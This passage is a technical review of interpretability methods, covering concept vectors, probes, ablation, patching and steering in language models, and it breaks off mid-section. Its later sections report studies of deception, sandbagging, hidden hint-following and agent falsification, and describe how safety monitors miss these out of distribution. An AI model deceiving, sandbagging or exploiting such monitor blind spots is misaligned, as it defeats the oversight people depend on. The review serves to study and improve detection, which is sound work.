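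In 3,200 training runs of toy networks with 1,024 features and 16 to 512 dimensions, the total came close to the maximum. Training therefore seems to produce arrangements more like the triangle than the pair at 60 degrees in these networks. If language models did the same, it would make more sense to interpret a whole eigenspace than to name its individual vectors. But Ivanov and colleagues have verified this property only in toy models. A large AGOP eigenvalue could also come from either many weak features or one strong one.

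Some features share dimensions because they are related. Ivanov and colleagues contrast the days of the week, whose order a model needs to represent, with topics such as marine biology and abstract algebra, which might overlap only because they rarely appear together. Wurgaft and colleagues found that Llama represents the days as a loop, which needs at least two dimensions. Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* describes smooth surfaces on which image models arrange colors by hue, saturation and lightness. One eigenvector could capture only part of either shape.

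### What sparse dictionaries recover

Sparse autoencoders, also called sparse dictionaries, aren't limited to $d$ perpendicular directions. The one that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used for Gemma-2-9B has about 16,000 directions for activations with 3,584 entries.

A sparse dictionary can recover overlapping features because it uses more information than an average of squares and products. If only one of the three features 120 degrees apart is active at a time, the activations lie on three rays from the origin, which a sparse dictionary can find. If all three are always active in independent, normally distributed amounts, the activations form a round cloud where no direction stands out, so the dictionary cannot recover the features. Recovery therefore depends on features rarely being active, which is also what makes superposition worthwhile in the toy networks.

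On language models, the results have been less clear. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes several drawbacks of learned dictionaries. One is absorption, in which a general feature stops responding in cases that a more specific feature covers. Some dictionary features also respond to several unrelated things. According to the 2026 overview *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, different teams got different dictionaries from the same model, and a feature that seemed to mean "God" might also respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text. The overview also reports that dictionaries generally did no better than simpler methods on practical tasks such as lie detection.

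A standard sparse autoencoder learns to reproduce activations, so it can include directions that have little effect on the model's output. The AGOP of a network leaves those directions out but mixes the ones that remain. The AGOP of a labeled probe can target a concept that a sparse autoencoder splits among several dictionary entries or misses.

### Are individual neurons less mixed than they seemed?

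Researchers turned to sparse dictionaries largely because individual neurons, the hidden units of a model's feedforward blocks, seemed to respond to unrelated things. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread much of this evidence. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and had helped establish the earlier view.

The most famous example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects pointed, V-shaped contours. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a Doberman's face or a snail's shell. Other neurons seem to gain related meanings as they develop. One that responded to the letters "iy" came to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself".

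Cammarata's preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B counted positive and negative activations of each neuron separately. About 90% had one main function, another 7% had two related functions, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. In GPT-2 XL, about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons had one main meaning. Cammarata's 2023 project interpreted only 1.7% of that model's neurons, but Zvi Mowshowitz warns in *I Can See Everything* against comparing that figure directly with the 90%. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, found that neurons are sparse, that short descriptions fit them, and that researchers can predict when they will be active.

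Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic reached a similar view in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to text about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and also to text about John the Evangelist. The two subjects are unrelated, but the neuron makes the word "John" more likely in both. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

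Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look mixed, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. He also doubts that researchers could guarantee a complete account of what a neuron does, since it may play a different role in combination with other neurons.

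Lawrence Chan's *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes superposition from polysemanticity, in which one neuron responds to several features. A layer could store perpendicular features along directions that don't line up with its neurons. Every neuron would then look polysemantic, even though the layer had no more features than dimensions. The Local Interaction Basis was designed for this case.

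Features can also be in superposition when every neuron has exactly one meaning. Each feedforward block of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons, and each neuron adds a multiple of its own fixed vector to the same running total of 4,096 entries. Those vectors cannot all be perpendicular, because there are more of them than entries. An AGOP computed on that running total, where researchers usually extract concept vectors, would face the same limit.

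Computing the AGOP at the neurons would avoid this problem, because each neuron has its own coordinate there. If the neurons are as clean as Cammarata argues, the diagonal of the matrix, which lists each neuron's energy, would be a better guide than the eigenvectors. Two neurons with equal energies and slightly correlated slopes would still produce eigenvectors that mix the two equally.

Labeled examples are still useful for detection, however. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output. These neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. They detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

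## Directions that predict a concept but that the model may not use

A concept vector can predict its concept almost perfectly and still play no part in producing the model's output. A probe's AGOP depends only on the activations, the labels and the settings of the fit. If the whole network is $g(h(x))$, where $h$ is the layers up to the one that supplies the activations and $g$ is the layers after it, then replacing $g$ would leave every activation and label unchanged, and therefore every concept vector too. The new layers could depend on the concept, ignore it, or return the same output for every prompt. More prompts wouldn't distinguish these cases, because the activations don't depend on $g$.

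Training shapes earlier layers to produce information that later layers use, so the presence of a concept at some layer is weak evidence that the model uses it. But the information may also be left over from the prompt, or accompany something else that the model uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that a probe may detect something that merely correlates with the concept, and that later layers may never use what the probe detects.

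### Two copies of the same concept

Suppose a concept $c$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and two entries of an activation each carry a noisy copy of it:

$$x_1 = c + n_1, \qquad x_2 = c + n_2$$

The noise terms are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 1 and 0.1. The later layers use only $x_1$.

The best linear probe weights each copy by the inverse of its noise variance, so its weights are in the ratio 1 to 10, and about 99% of the squared weight is on $x_2$, the entry that the network ignores. A nonlinear probe would not correct this, because the exact probability that $c = +1$ is $\sigma(2(x_1 + 10x_2))$, which depends on the same weighted sum. Even a perfect RFM would therefore return the same top eigenvector.

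This probe is right about 99.95% of the time. The network can use only the sign of $x_1$, so it is right only 84% of the time. Its gradient lies along $(1, 0)$, 84 degrees from the probe's direction. The probe's direction is the best one for predicting the concept, but the network uses a different one.

Researchers have found similar gaps in trained models. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that a probe was 100% accurate at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, a model that handles both images and text, but interventions had an effect in only part of the network. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes both kinds of mismatch in image models that count objects. In the middle layers, swapping the activations for the objects changed the answer, although probes could recover little about the count. In the final layer,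 a probe could recover the count from these activations, but swapping them no longer changed the answer.

### Reading directions and encoding directions

A probe can also give weight to an entry that carries no information about the concept. Let

$$x_1 = c + n, \qquad x_2 = n$$

where $n$ is unrelated to $c$. The best probe is $x_1 - x_2$, which removes the noise and recovers $c$ exactly. Its AGOP has the top eigenvector $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, with half of its squared weight on $x_2$. If $x_2$ were $n/10$ instead, the best probe would be $x_1 - 10x_2$, with 99% of its squared weight on an entry that is independent of the concept.

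In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) use the first example to warn against a common mistake in brain research, reading a classifier's weights as a map of where a signal comes from. One sensor picks up a brain signal mixed with the heartbeat, and another picks up only the heartbeat. A classifier needs both sensors, so it also gives weight to the one that picks up no brain signal, and a surgeon who used the weights to locate the signal might cut in the wrong place.

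A reading direction, which they call an extraction filter, gives the weights that best recover a signal from the data. An encoding direction, which they call an activation pattern, shows how the data change when the signal changes. Here the reading direction is $(1, -1)$ and the encoding direction is $(1, 0)$. The two directions are the same when the entries are uncorrelated and have equal variance, but correlated noise usually makes them differ.

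For linear probes, Haufe and colleagues prove that a simple formula converts one into the other. If $w$ is the reading direction and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the data, the encoding direction is

$$a = \frac{\Sigma w}{w^\top \Sigma w}$$

In the example, if $n$ has variance $s^2$, then

$$\Sigma w = \begin{pmatrix} 1+s^2 & s^2 \\ s^2 & s^2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

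The product $\Sigma w$ contains the covariance between each activation entry and the probe's output. For an ordinary least-squares probe with labels of 0 and 1, it points along the difference of class means. A researcher can also multiply the top eigenvector of an RFM's AGOP by $\Sigma$, using activations already collected, to see how activations typically change as the projection onto that eigenvector increases. But the theorem doesn't cover nonlinear probes, which Haufe and colleagues note are just as difficult to interpret.

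The distinction affects steering because a probe's gradient is a reading direction. A real change in the concept moves the activation along $(1, 0)$, but a step along $(1, -1)$ also lowers $x_2$. If $n$ measures how formal the text is, and some later layer reads formality from $x_2$, then steering toward the concept along $(1, -1)$ will also make the text less formal.

There is some evidence that encoding directions work better for interventions. In a simulation in *Navigating Neural Space* (2022), the weights of standard classifiers pointed away from the true concept direction, while a vector based on activation patterns recovered it. The steering scores from Davarmanesh and colleagues are mixed. Their closest comparison between an encoding direction and its reading direction is between the difference of class means and linear regression. With the best token for each method, the difference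 of class means scored higher than linear regression, but the RFM, also a reading direction, beat both.

If the prompts that contain a concept are also longer, an encoding direction such as the difference of means includes a component for length, which a probe could subtract. The later layers need not use either the encoding direction or the probe's direction. In this example, they might use $x_1$ alone, $x_1 - x_2$, or neither.

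### Comparing concept directions with the model's own gradients

Researchers can learn more about the later layers by differentiating through them. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) compares directions found by probes with an AGOP of the language model itself. The comparison covers two Pythia models, with 410 million and one billion parameters, at 19 checkpoints from training step 1 to step 143,000.

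At each checkpoint and layer, they took the gradient of the next-token loss with respect to the activations. This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. They averaged the outer products over up to eight positions in each of 1,000 text sequences to get the matrix $G$. They also trained linear probes for 12 concepts, which included how common a word is, its part of speech, its grammatical relation to other words, and whether a name refers to a person, organization or location. The weights of each probe span a small subspace with one or more directions. If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular directions of length one that span it, the subspace's share of the total gradient energy is

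$$\pi = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(U^\top G U)}{\mathrm{tr}(G)}$$

where the trace, $\mathrm{tr}$, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A random subspace with $k$ of the $d$ dimensions has an expected share of $k/d$. In the example with two copies of a concept, the network's gradient lies entirely along $x_1$, so the probe's direction gets only about 1% of the energy, compared with 50% for a random direction in two dimensions.

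A probe can score well by memorizing each word's label, and that memorization may make its directions overlap with the gradients. To correct for this, Wang and colleagues used control tasks, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced in 2019. In a control task for parts of speech, each distinct word gets a random part of speech and keeps it wherever it appears. The random labels have the same overall frequencies as the real ones, but a probe can learn them only by memorizing words. Wang and colleagues use selectivity, the real probe's score minus the control probe's score, to measure how well a concept can be decoded.

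They correct the energy share in the same way. Concept Energy is the base-2 logarithm of $\pi/(k/d)$ for the real probe, minus the same quantity for the control probe. When both subspaces have the same dimension, this simplifies to

$$\mathrm{CE} = \log_2 \frac{\pi_{\text{real}}}{\pi_{\text{control}}}$$

A Concept Energy of 1 therefore means that the real probe's subspace has twice the control's share of the energy.

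The control matters because poorly fitted probes can overlap more with the gradients than good ones. When the researchers trained part-of-speech probes on only 1/64 of the data, median accuracy fell from 82% to 72%, but the peak of the uncorrected overlap roughly tripled. The peak of Concept Energy rose by only about 6%. Subspaces with one direction give noisier results than larger ones. For part of speech, Concept Energy was typically about eight times the expected noise with all 15 directions but only about three times with one. Comparing a single concept vector with a network's AGOP therefore requires many random directions for reference.

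Concept Energy stayed near zero during the first 32 steps. From step 64 onward, it was positive in 90% of the measurements on the larger model and 87% on the smaller one. Its first clear peak usually came before the steepest rise in selectivity, but this result depends on how one defines the main event in an energy curve:

| Event in the energy curve | Pythia-410M: before / same time / after | Pythia-1B: before / same time / after |
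|---|---|---|
| First clear peak | 11 / 1 / 0 | 9 / 2 / 1 |
| Highest point | 8 / 2 / 2 | 7 / 3 / 2 |
| Half of the total accumulated | 4 / 5 / 3 | 4 / 5 / 3 |

Each entry counts concepts whose energy event came before, at about the same time as, or after the steepest rise in selectivity.

The Concept Energy and probe curves also diverge later in training. In the larger model, Concept Energy for part of speech, kinds of noun and several other concepts peaked early, mostly between steps 64 and 1,000, then declined but stayed positive. The probes still decoded these concepts well. But nearly half of all the energy curves had more than one peak, and the energy for word frequency ended high.

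The model's behavior can follow a different course from both energy and probe selectivity. Wang and colleagues found that predictions were closest to simple word frequencies at step 256 in the smaller model and step 128 in the larger one. The predictions then moved away as training continued, but probes could still decode word frequency well. For subject-verb agreement in the smaller model, energy peaked and selectivity rose most steeply at around step 300 to 360, but accuracy on a grammar test rose most steeply only at around step 1,400.

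### Why a loss gradient is not a test of use

A loss gradient comes closer than a probe's accuracy to measuring whether a model uses a direction, because the loss has zero slope along any direction that the later layers ignore. But Wang and colleagues warn that Concept Energy does not measure causal reliance and that nobody should cite it as evidence that a model uses a concept.

One reason is that the loss has a small slope when the model is already confident and right. Suppose the model chooses between two tokens, and the difference between their scores is $m = w \cdot h$, with positive values favoring the correct one. The model gives the correct token a probability of $p = \sigma(m)$, and the loss is $-\log p$. Its gradient is

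$$\nabla_h(-\log p) = -(1-p)\,w$$

At $p = 0.5$, the squared slope is $0.25\|w\|^2$. At $p = 0.99$, it is $0.0001\|w\|^2$, 2,500 times smaller. Yet the model still depends heavily on $w$ at $p = 0.99$, because setting $w \cdot h$ to zero would lower the probability from 99% to 50%. Averaging over many predictions reduces the difference, since a model that is 99% confident should be wrong about once in 100 times, and the slope is large when it is wrong. The average squared slope is still about 25 times smaller than at 50% confidence.

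Concept Energy is a share of the total, so it wouldn't change if every gradient shrank by the same factor. But it would fall if the model became confident mainly on the tokens for which the concept matters. The decline for part of speech might therefore mean that the model uses the concept less, or that it has become confident in those predictions.

Differentiating the model's output instead of its loss avoids this problem, because the gradient of $m$ is $w$ however confident the model is. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) measures an image classifier's reliance on a concept this way. One of its measures is the mean squared slope of the output along a concept direction $v$, which is the gradient energy $v^\top G v$, where $G$ is the AGOP of the later layers.

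The researchers trained the classifier to distinguish landbirds from waterbirds, using images in which every landbird was on land and every waterbird was on water. With ordinary training, accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background was 51.6%. They then penalized reliance on the direction that distinguished water from land, and several versions of the penalty raised this accuracy to between 93% and 97.7%. With the version based on gradient energy, the original probe could still detect the background almost perfectly, even though the model had largely stopped relying on the background.

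However, zero energy along one direction doesn't prove that the model has stopped using a concept. When Fel and colleagues kept the penalized direction fixed during training, the earlier layers moved the information about the background to a new direction, so the researchers had to recalculate the direction regularly. The gradient can also be close to zero because the output is saturated, even if the output depends on the concept.

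### Removing a direction

A more direct test is to remove the direction and see whether the model's behavior changes. The simplest version subtracts each activation's component along a direction $v$ of length one:

$$h' = h - (v \cdot h)\,v$$

The model then continues from $h'$. Yanai Elazar and colleagues used this kind of removal in 2021 and called the method amnesic probing. They found that the properties a probe decodes best are not necessarily the ones whose removal most harms the model's performance.

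If removing a direction barely changes a network's accuracy, the network depends little on that direction, but it may still depend on the concept the direction predicts. In the example with two copies, removing the probe's direction changes $x_1$ to about $0.99x_1 - 0.10x_2$. The network's accuracy falls only from 84% to 82%, even though the concept is the only thing it uses.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that the removal of a concept has to be both complete, eliminating all information about the concept, and selective, leaving unrelated information intact. Completeness is hard to achieve. Fel and colleagues used an erasure method called LEACE to give activations for land and water backgrounds the same mean, which should stop any linear probe from distinguishing them. A newly trained linear probe scored only 0.59, where 0.5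 is chance, but a nonlinear probe still scored above 0.98. Information about the background remained in the correlations between entries, as in the function $x_1x_2$, and within two layers the network had made it linearly readable again.

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) tested removal on a task with a known rule for the correct answer. The researchers trained small two-layer language models on nested brackets such as ([{}]). To close a bracket correctly, a model has to find the most recent one that is still open. Probes could also decode how deeply nested each position was and how far apart brackets were in the nested structure.

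On the harder versions of the task, removing the directions for depth had no effect on accuracy. Removing a few directions for distance had almost no effect, although removing the same number of random directions lowered accuracy substantially. By contrast, blocking the attention link from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket lowered accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for a random link. However, other interventions suggested that depth and distance help determine where the model directs its attention, so the model may use this information indirectly, in a way that removing the directions didn't reveal.

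Tiwari and colleagues applied removal to a linear probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. A linear probe's weight vector is also the top eigenvector of its AGOP, so the results apply directly to such eigenvectors. They told the model to answer true-or-false questions deceptively and described its activations using 16,384 directions from a sparse autoencoder. They then made two rankings of these directions, one by alignment with the probe and one by how strongly small changes along each direction affected the difference between the model's scores for "True" and "False". The top 100 directions in the two rankings had only 12 in common, though fewer than one would be expected by chance.

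Removing the shared directions changed between 13% and 27% of the model's answers, depending on the number removed. Removing directions that ranked high only for the probe changed about 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. The gap between shared and probe-specific directions was smaller when they were ranked on half of the data and tested on the other half. Removing shared directions then changed 12.2% of answers, and removing probe-specific ones changed 8.5%. Removing the probe-specific directions had the largest effect on the probe's own output. So alignment with a probe is some evidence that the model uses a direction, but much weaker evidence than the probe's accuracy might suggest.

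### Swapping activations between prompts

Removal can produce activations that the model never encounters. Activation patching avoids this by running the model on two inputs and replacing an activation from the first run with the corresponding activation from the second. If the output changes to match the second input, the replaced activation contains information that the model uses at that point. Sharma and colleagues recovered none of the correct answers when they patched their bracket models just before the second layer's attention step, and all of them when they patched just after it. This showed that the models retrieve the matching bracket in that step.

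To test a single direction, researchers replace only the component along $v$. If $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the activations from the two runs, the patched activation is

$$h' = h_A + \big(v \cdot (h_B - h_A)\big)\,v$$

This version can be misleading, as Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda pointed out in 2023. Suppose $x_1$ carries the concept but the later layers ignore it, while $x_2$ is zero on every real input but would change the output if it moved. The two inputs have activations $(-1, 0)$ and $(1, 0)$. Replacing $x_1$ does nothing because the later layers ignore it, and replacing $x_2$ does nothing because both inputs have the same value. But patching along $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ gives

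$$h' = (-1, 0) + \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{(1, 1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0, 1)$$

Now $x_2$ is 1 and the output changes. The direction passes the test even though it combines an entry that the network doesn't use with one that real inputs never activate.

Patching the entire activation exposes this illusion, because the patched activation is $(1, 0)$ and the output does not change. A direction is therefore suspect if patching along it has a larger effect than patching the full activation. A kernel probe gives no weight to an entry that never varies, so the risk is greatest for directions that researchers find by searching for large effects. But most entries of real activations vary at least slightly, so concept vectors from probes need the same check.

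### What successful steering proves

Steering is also an intervention, and the vectors from Beaglehole and colleagues clearly change what models write. This shows that the later layers respond when activations are shifted along those vectors, but not that the model normally relies on them.

In the example with two copies, consider a typical input with $x_1 = x_2 = -1$. Adding 20 times the probe's concept vector raises $x_1$ by 2, to +1, and the network changes its answer. Steering succeeds even though 99% of the vector's squared weight is on an entry that the network ignores. The step also raises $x_2$ to about 19, far outside its normal range. Average activations with and without the concept differ by only 2.2 along this vector, so the step is about nine times the natural difference. A step of that size would raise $x_1$ by only 0.22. Comparing the steering coefficient with the natural difference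 is therefore a simple way to spot vectors that work only with very large steps.

Different vectors can also steer toward the same behavior. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compared vectors from seven kinds of prompts. For a given behavior, the vectors pointed in clearly different directions but worked about equally well. The model could be using several directions, or the vectors could all overlap with one direction that it uses. Steering with each vector separately can't distinguish between these possibilities.

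Steering may deserve more credit as evidence that a model uses a direction. *Line of Sight* (2025), which studies models that process images and text, argues that showing such use requires showing that the direction affects the model's outputs, and treats steering as a way to do so. Unlike a probe's accuracy, a successful steering experiment can't result from correlation alone. The effects of steering are also often specific. When a vector makes a model describe a football player as the author of the *Principia*, the later layers must have some way of turning movement along that vector into text about Isaac Newton. That mechanism probably also plays a part in how the model normally writes about Newton.

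This argument is strongest when a small step produces a specific effect and random vectors of the same length do not. Even then, it doesn't show how much the model's normal behavior depends on the vector. A researcher can test this on ordinary prompts by replacing each activation's component along the vector with the component from a prompt that lacks the concept. If the model still expresses the concept, it must be getting the information from somewhere else. That matters much more to someone explaining why the model produced a particular answer than to someone who only wants to change its output.

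## What concept-monitoring results do and do not show

A monitor is worth running if it can distinguish reliably enough between text that contains a concept and text that doesn't, even if it doesn't find the directions that the model uses. Beaglehole's team tested RFM detectors by this standard in work published in *Science* on February 19, 2026, according to UC San Diego.

The team used seven benchmarks. Four concern hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements by a language model. The others are AgentHarm (harmful requests to AI agents), ToxicChat (toxic messages) and TruthGen (truthful and untruthful answers). The team compared the RFM with linear regression, logistic regression, an older method that uses PCA, and language models that judged the text directly. It could not test closed commercial models such as Claude.

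### How much of the accuracy comes from the AGOP

On HaluEval, one of the hallucination benchmarks, the preprint reports 91.6% accuracy for an RFM and 92.8% for logistic regression at the best single layer of the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. Combining all the layers raised these scores to 93.8% and 93.5%, respectively. The RFM gained 2.2 points and finished 0.3 points ahead of logistic regression.

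On a transfer task, where the test data differ from the training data, the single-layer RFM scored 82.0% and single-layer logistic regression scored 71.0%. But the single-layer RFM's lead over linear regression, another simple probe, was at most 3.4 points on the four hallucination benchmarks. One of the test sets has only 50 items, so a single item changes the score by two points, and an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 points.

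The preprint's results for AgentHarm, ToxicChat and TruthGen make it possible to separate the two sources of improvement. They cover Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 9 billion. The scores are F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of positive items that the detector catches. A perfect detector scores 1. Averaged over the three models and three benchmarks, the scores were:

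| Probe at each layer | Best single layer | All layers combined |
|---|---|---|
| RFM | 0.772 | 0.802 |
| Linear regression | 0.762 | 0.797 |
| Logistic regression | 0.736 | 0.776 |

A linear regression combined the layers in the first two rows, and a logistic regression did so in the third. Combining layers raised the average by 0.03 to 0.04 for every probe. Replacing the linear regression probe with an RFM raised the average by 0.01 at a single layer and by 0.005 with layers combined.

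The averages combine opposite results from different benchmarks. At a single layer, the RFM beat linear regression on AgentHarm for all three models and lost to it on ToxicChat for all three. On TruthGen, their scores differed by at most 0.01. The RFM's largest lead was on AgentHarm with the larger Llama model, where it scored 0.850 to linear regression's 0.669. Combining the layers narrowed that lead to 0.847 against 0.825, so in that case linear regression seems to have trailed mainly because it used only one layer.

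Even the remaining lead may not come from the AGOP, because an RFM differs from linear regression in its kernel as well as in its AGOP reweighting. A kernel probe without the reweighting would separate the two effects, but the comparison doesn't include one.

Some of the language models that judged the text were weak baselines for the detectors. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored only 0.127 on AgentHarm. If half of the items were harmful, a detector that flagged everything would score 0.67, so GPT-4o must have missed most of the harmful ones. Its low score probably reflects the instructions it received more than its ability to recognize a harmful request. Much stronger judges have come out since.

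### Two later applications

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) later used the RFM to look for motivated reasoning, in which a model adopts an answer because of a hint and then writes a justification that omits the hint. They gave three models, each with four to eight billion parameters, multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks. Each model answered every question without a hint and again with hints toward each option. A hint could be an expert's opinion, an answer the model had supposedly already given, or a tag marking one choice as correct.

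A case counted as "motivated" if the model chose the hinted option only when it saw the hint, and "aligned" if it chose that option either way. The analysis excluded cases in which the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint. RFM probes using activations from the end of the reasoning separated motivated from aligned cases better than GPT-5 nano, a small language model that read the whole text. RFM probes using activations from before the reasoning began predicted motivated cases about as well as GPT-5 nano. RFM probes also did better than linear probes.

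The labels are unusually good because they record what the model did when the prompt changed, not what a judge thought of its text. But if the model usually answers correctly without help, the hint is correct in most aligned cases and wrong in most motivated ones. A probe could then do well by detecting whether the hinted answer fits the question. Testing only on hints toward wrong answers would remove this shortcut.

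A test by researchers at Leiden University was less favorable to the RFM. Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, used sentences from company reports and news articles. For each of three topics, human experts had labeled 2,000 sentences according to whether they concerned that topic. The researchers extracted the top five AGOP eigenvectors at every layer of four models, set their signs from the labels, and scored new sentences by their average cosine similarity to the vectors. They compared this with a linear probe at each layer and a logistic regression that combined the probes' scores. The table gives the range of accuracies over the four models, except for word counts, which need no model:

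| Method | Environmental | Social | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | 94.3–95.1% | 91.5–92.2% | 85.9–86.3% |
| First RFM vector | 89.2–93.6% | 81.8–86.8% | 77.0–84.6% |
| Average of five RFM vectors | 84.4–94.0% | 76.8–83.4% | 80.2–84.0% |
| The model's own answer | 86.4–93.0% | 80.4–83.6% | 75.6–84.2% |
| Word counts | 88.3% | 86.5% | 85.6% |

The linear probes were more accurate than the RFM vectors for every model and topic. The table slightly favors the probes, because their scores come from cross-validation on all 2,000 sentences while the RFM trained on 1,000. But the probes were also more accurate when both methods used the same training and test sentences.

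This doesn't prove that the AGOP finds worse directions, because the logistic regression learned how much weight to give each layer, whereas the RFM score weighted all layers equally. Beaglehole's team also learned how to combine the layers, and its results suggest that this step matters more than the choice of probe. Equal weighting may also explain why averaging all five vectors was less accurate than using the first alone in nine of the twelve combinations of model and topic, since the average gives the fifth eigenvector as much influence as the first.

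A logistic regression on the frequencies of words and word pairs beat every RFM score on governance, and the best linear probe scored less than one point higher than the regression. A detector that finds a concept in activations may therefore be using little more than vocabulary.

### Detectors on unfamiliar data

Probes that rely on vocabulary or other shortcuts can be accurate when the test items resemble the training items but fail on new data. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes for malicious requests were more than 98% accurate on familiar kinds of data, but their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on other datasets. In some cases, they mislabeled nearly every item. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) attributes most of the performance of a leading hallucination detector to spurious correlations.

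Deception detectors have similar problems. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a linear probe on role-playing scenarios, using activations from the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. They measured its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen deceptive example higher than a randomly chosen honest one, for which chance is 0.5. The probe's AUROC was 0.874 and 0.706 on two tests about concealed insider trading, and 0.606 on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on an evaluation. Probes trained on data from each of these tests reached between 0.869 and 0.950. The activations thus contained the information, but the first probe had learned a direction from the role-playing data that didn't generalize reliably.

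Yoo and Skapars then looked for better directions among the top 100 principal components of the role-playing activations. They used labeled examples from each new test to choose 8 to 15 components, but still trained the probe only on role-playing. The probe's score rose from 0.706 to 0.929 on the harder insider-trading test and from 0.606 to 0.832 on sandbagging.

Choosing the components that mattered most to the original probe gave no such improvement, and those components transferred about as poorly as the full activations. They were ranked by the size of their weight times their standard deviation. For a linear probe, the square of that product is the component's gradient energy once all components have the same variance, so the experiment in effect tested the diagonal of an AGOP. An RFM might select differently, but it too favors the directions that matter most on its training data.

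One reason for such failures is that researchers often create deceptive examples by instructing the model to deceive. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) finds that probes can detect this kind of prompt without distinguishing successful from failed deception. *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* reports a similar gap for Llama. Probes identified a prompt's domain almost perfectly (AUROC 0.999), but the best probe for the model's future behavior reached 0.801. It was only 5.1 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the more common outcome. That gain disappeared in five of six cases when the researchers trained a probe in one domain and tested it in another.

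A monitor with a high AUROC can also be weak, because AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, including many that would flag far too much harmless text. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the agents' runs that contained falsification when the threshold was set to flag 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when it was set to flag 1%. If the scores had followed two bell curves of equal width, a probe with that AUROC would have caught about 70% at the 1% setting. Some neutral turns therefore probably scored as high as real falsification.

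False alarms also add up over a long task. If each of the 20 turns in an innocent run independently has a 2% chance of a false alarm, there is a 33% chance of at least one. At 1% per turn, the chance is still 18%.

Detection rates can be much lower on unfamiliar data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) trained deception probes on true facts that followed an instruction to be either honest or deceptive. On other kinds of deception, the AUROC was between 0.57 and 0.72, and the probes caught 1.8 to 7.5% of cases at a 1% false-positive rate. Detection at such a low false-positive rate is hard to measure with small test sets. One of the paper's two deception tests has only 27 honest examples, so a single false alarm gives a false-positive rate of 3.7%.

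More varied training data can help. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* reports that adding four writing styles to the training data produced probes that worked on new styles. Using different probes for different kinds of deception may help more. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a single universal probe improved AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception would have improved it by 0.108. That choice used the test results, so 0.108 is an upper limit, but experiments with artificial data suggested that a monitor could reach it if its users knew the type of deception in advance. The choice of prompts for creating the training examples explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance.

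### Reliable steering and good detection

*SteeringControl* (2025) tested five steering-vector methods on Qwen and Llama models and found that success depended on the combination of method, model and behavior. Poor combinations could strongly affect behaviors they were not meant to change.

Average results can hide failures on individual prompts. For example, if a vector raises the probability of the desired answer by 0.3 on 70% of prompts and lowers it by 0.2 on the other 30%, the average effect is still a gain of 0.15.

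*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, which linked unreliable steering to disagreement among the activation differences, also found that steering was less reliable when activations with and without the behavior overlapped more along the steering vector. Changing the style of the training prompts didn't solve the problem, because vectors from different styles tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviors. This suggests that the problem comes partly from how the model represents a behavior, which may not be along a single straight line.

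Bajwa and Poesio found that the best detector of a behavior is often not its best steering vector. They compared logistic regression with the difference of class means for three behaviors in Llama 3.1. To make the comparison fair, they scaled every vector so that a coefficient of 1 covered the average gap between activations with and without the behavior.

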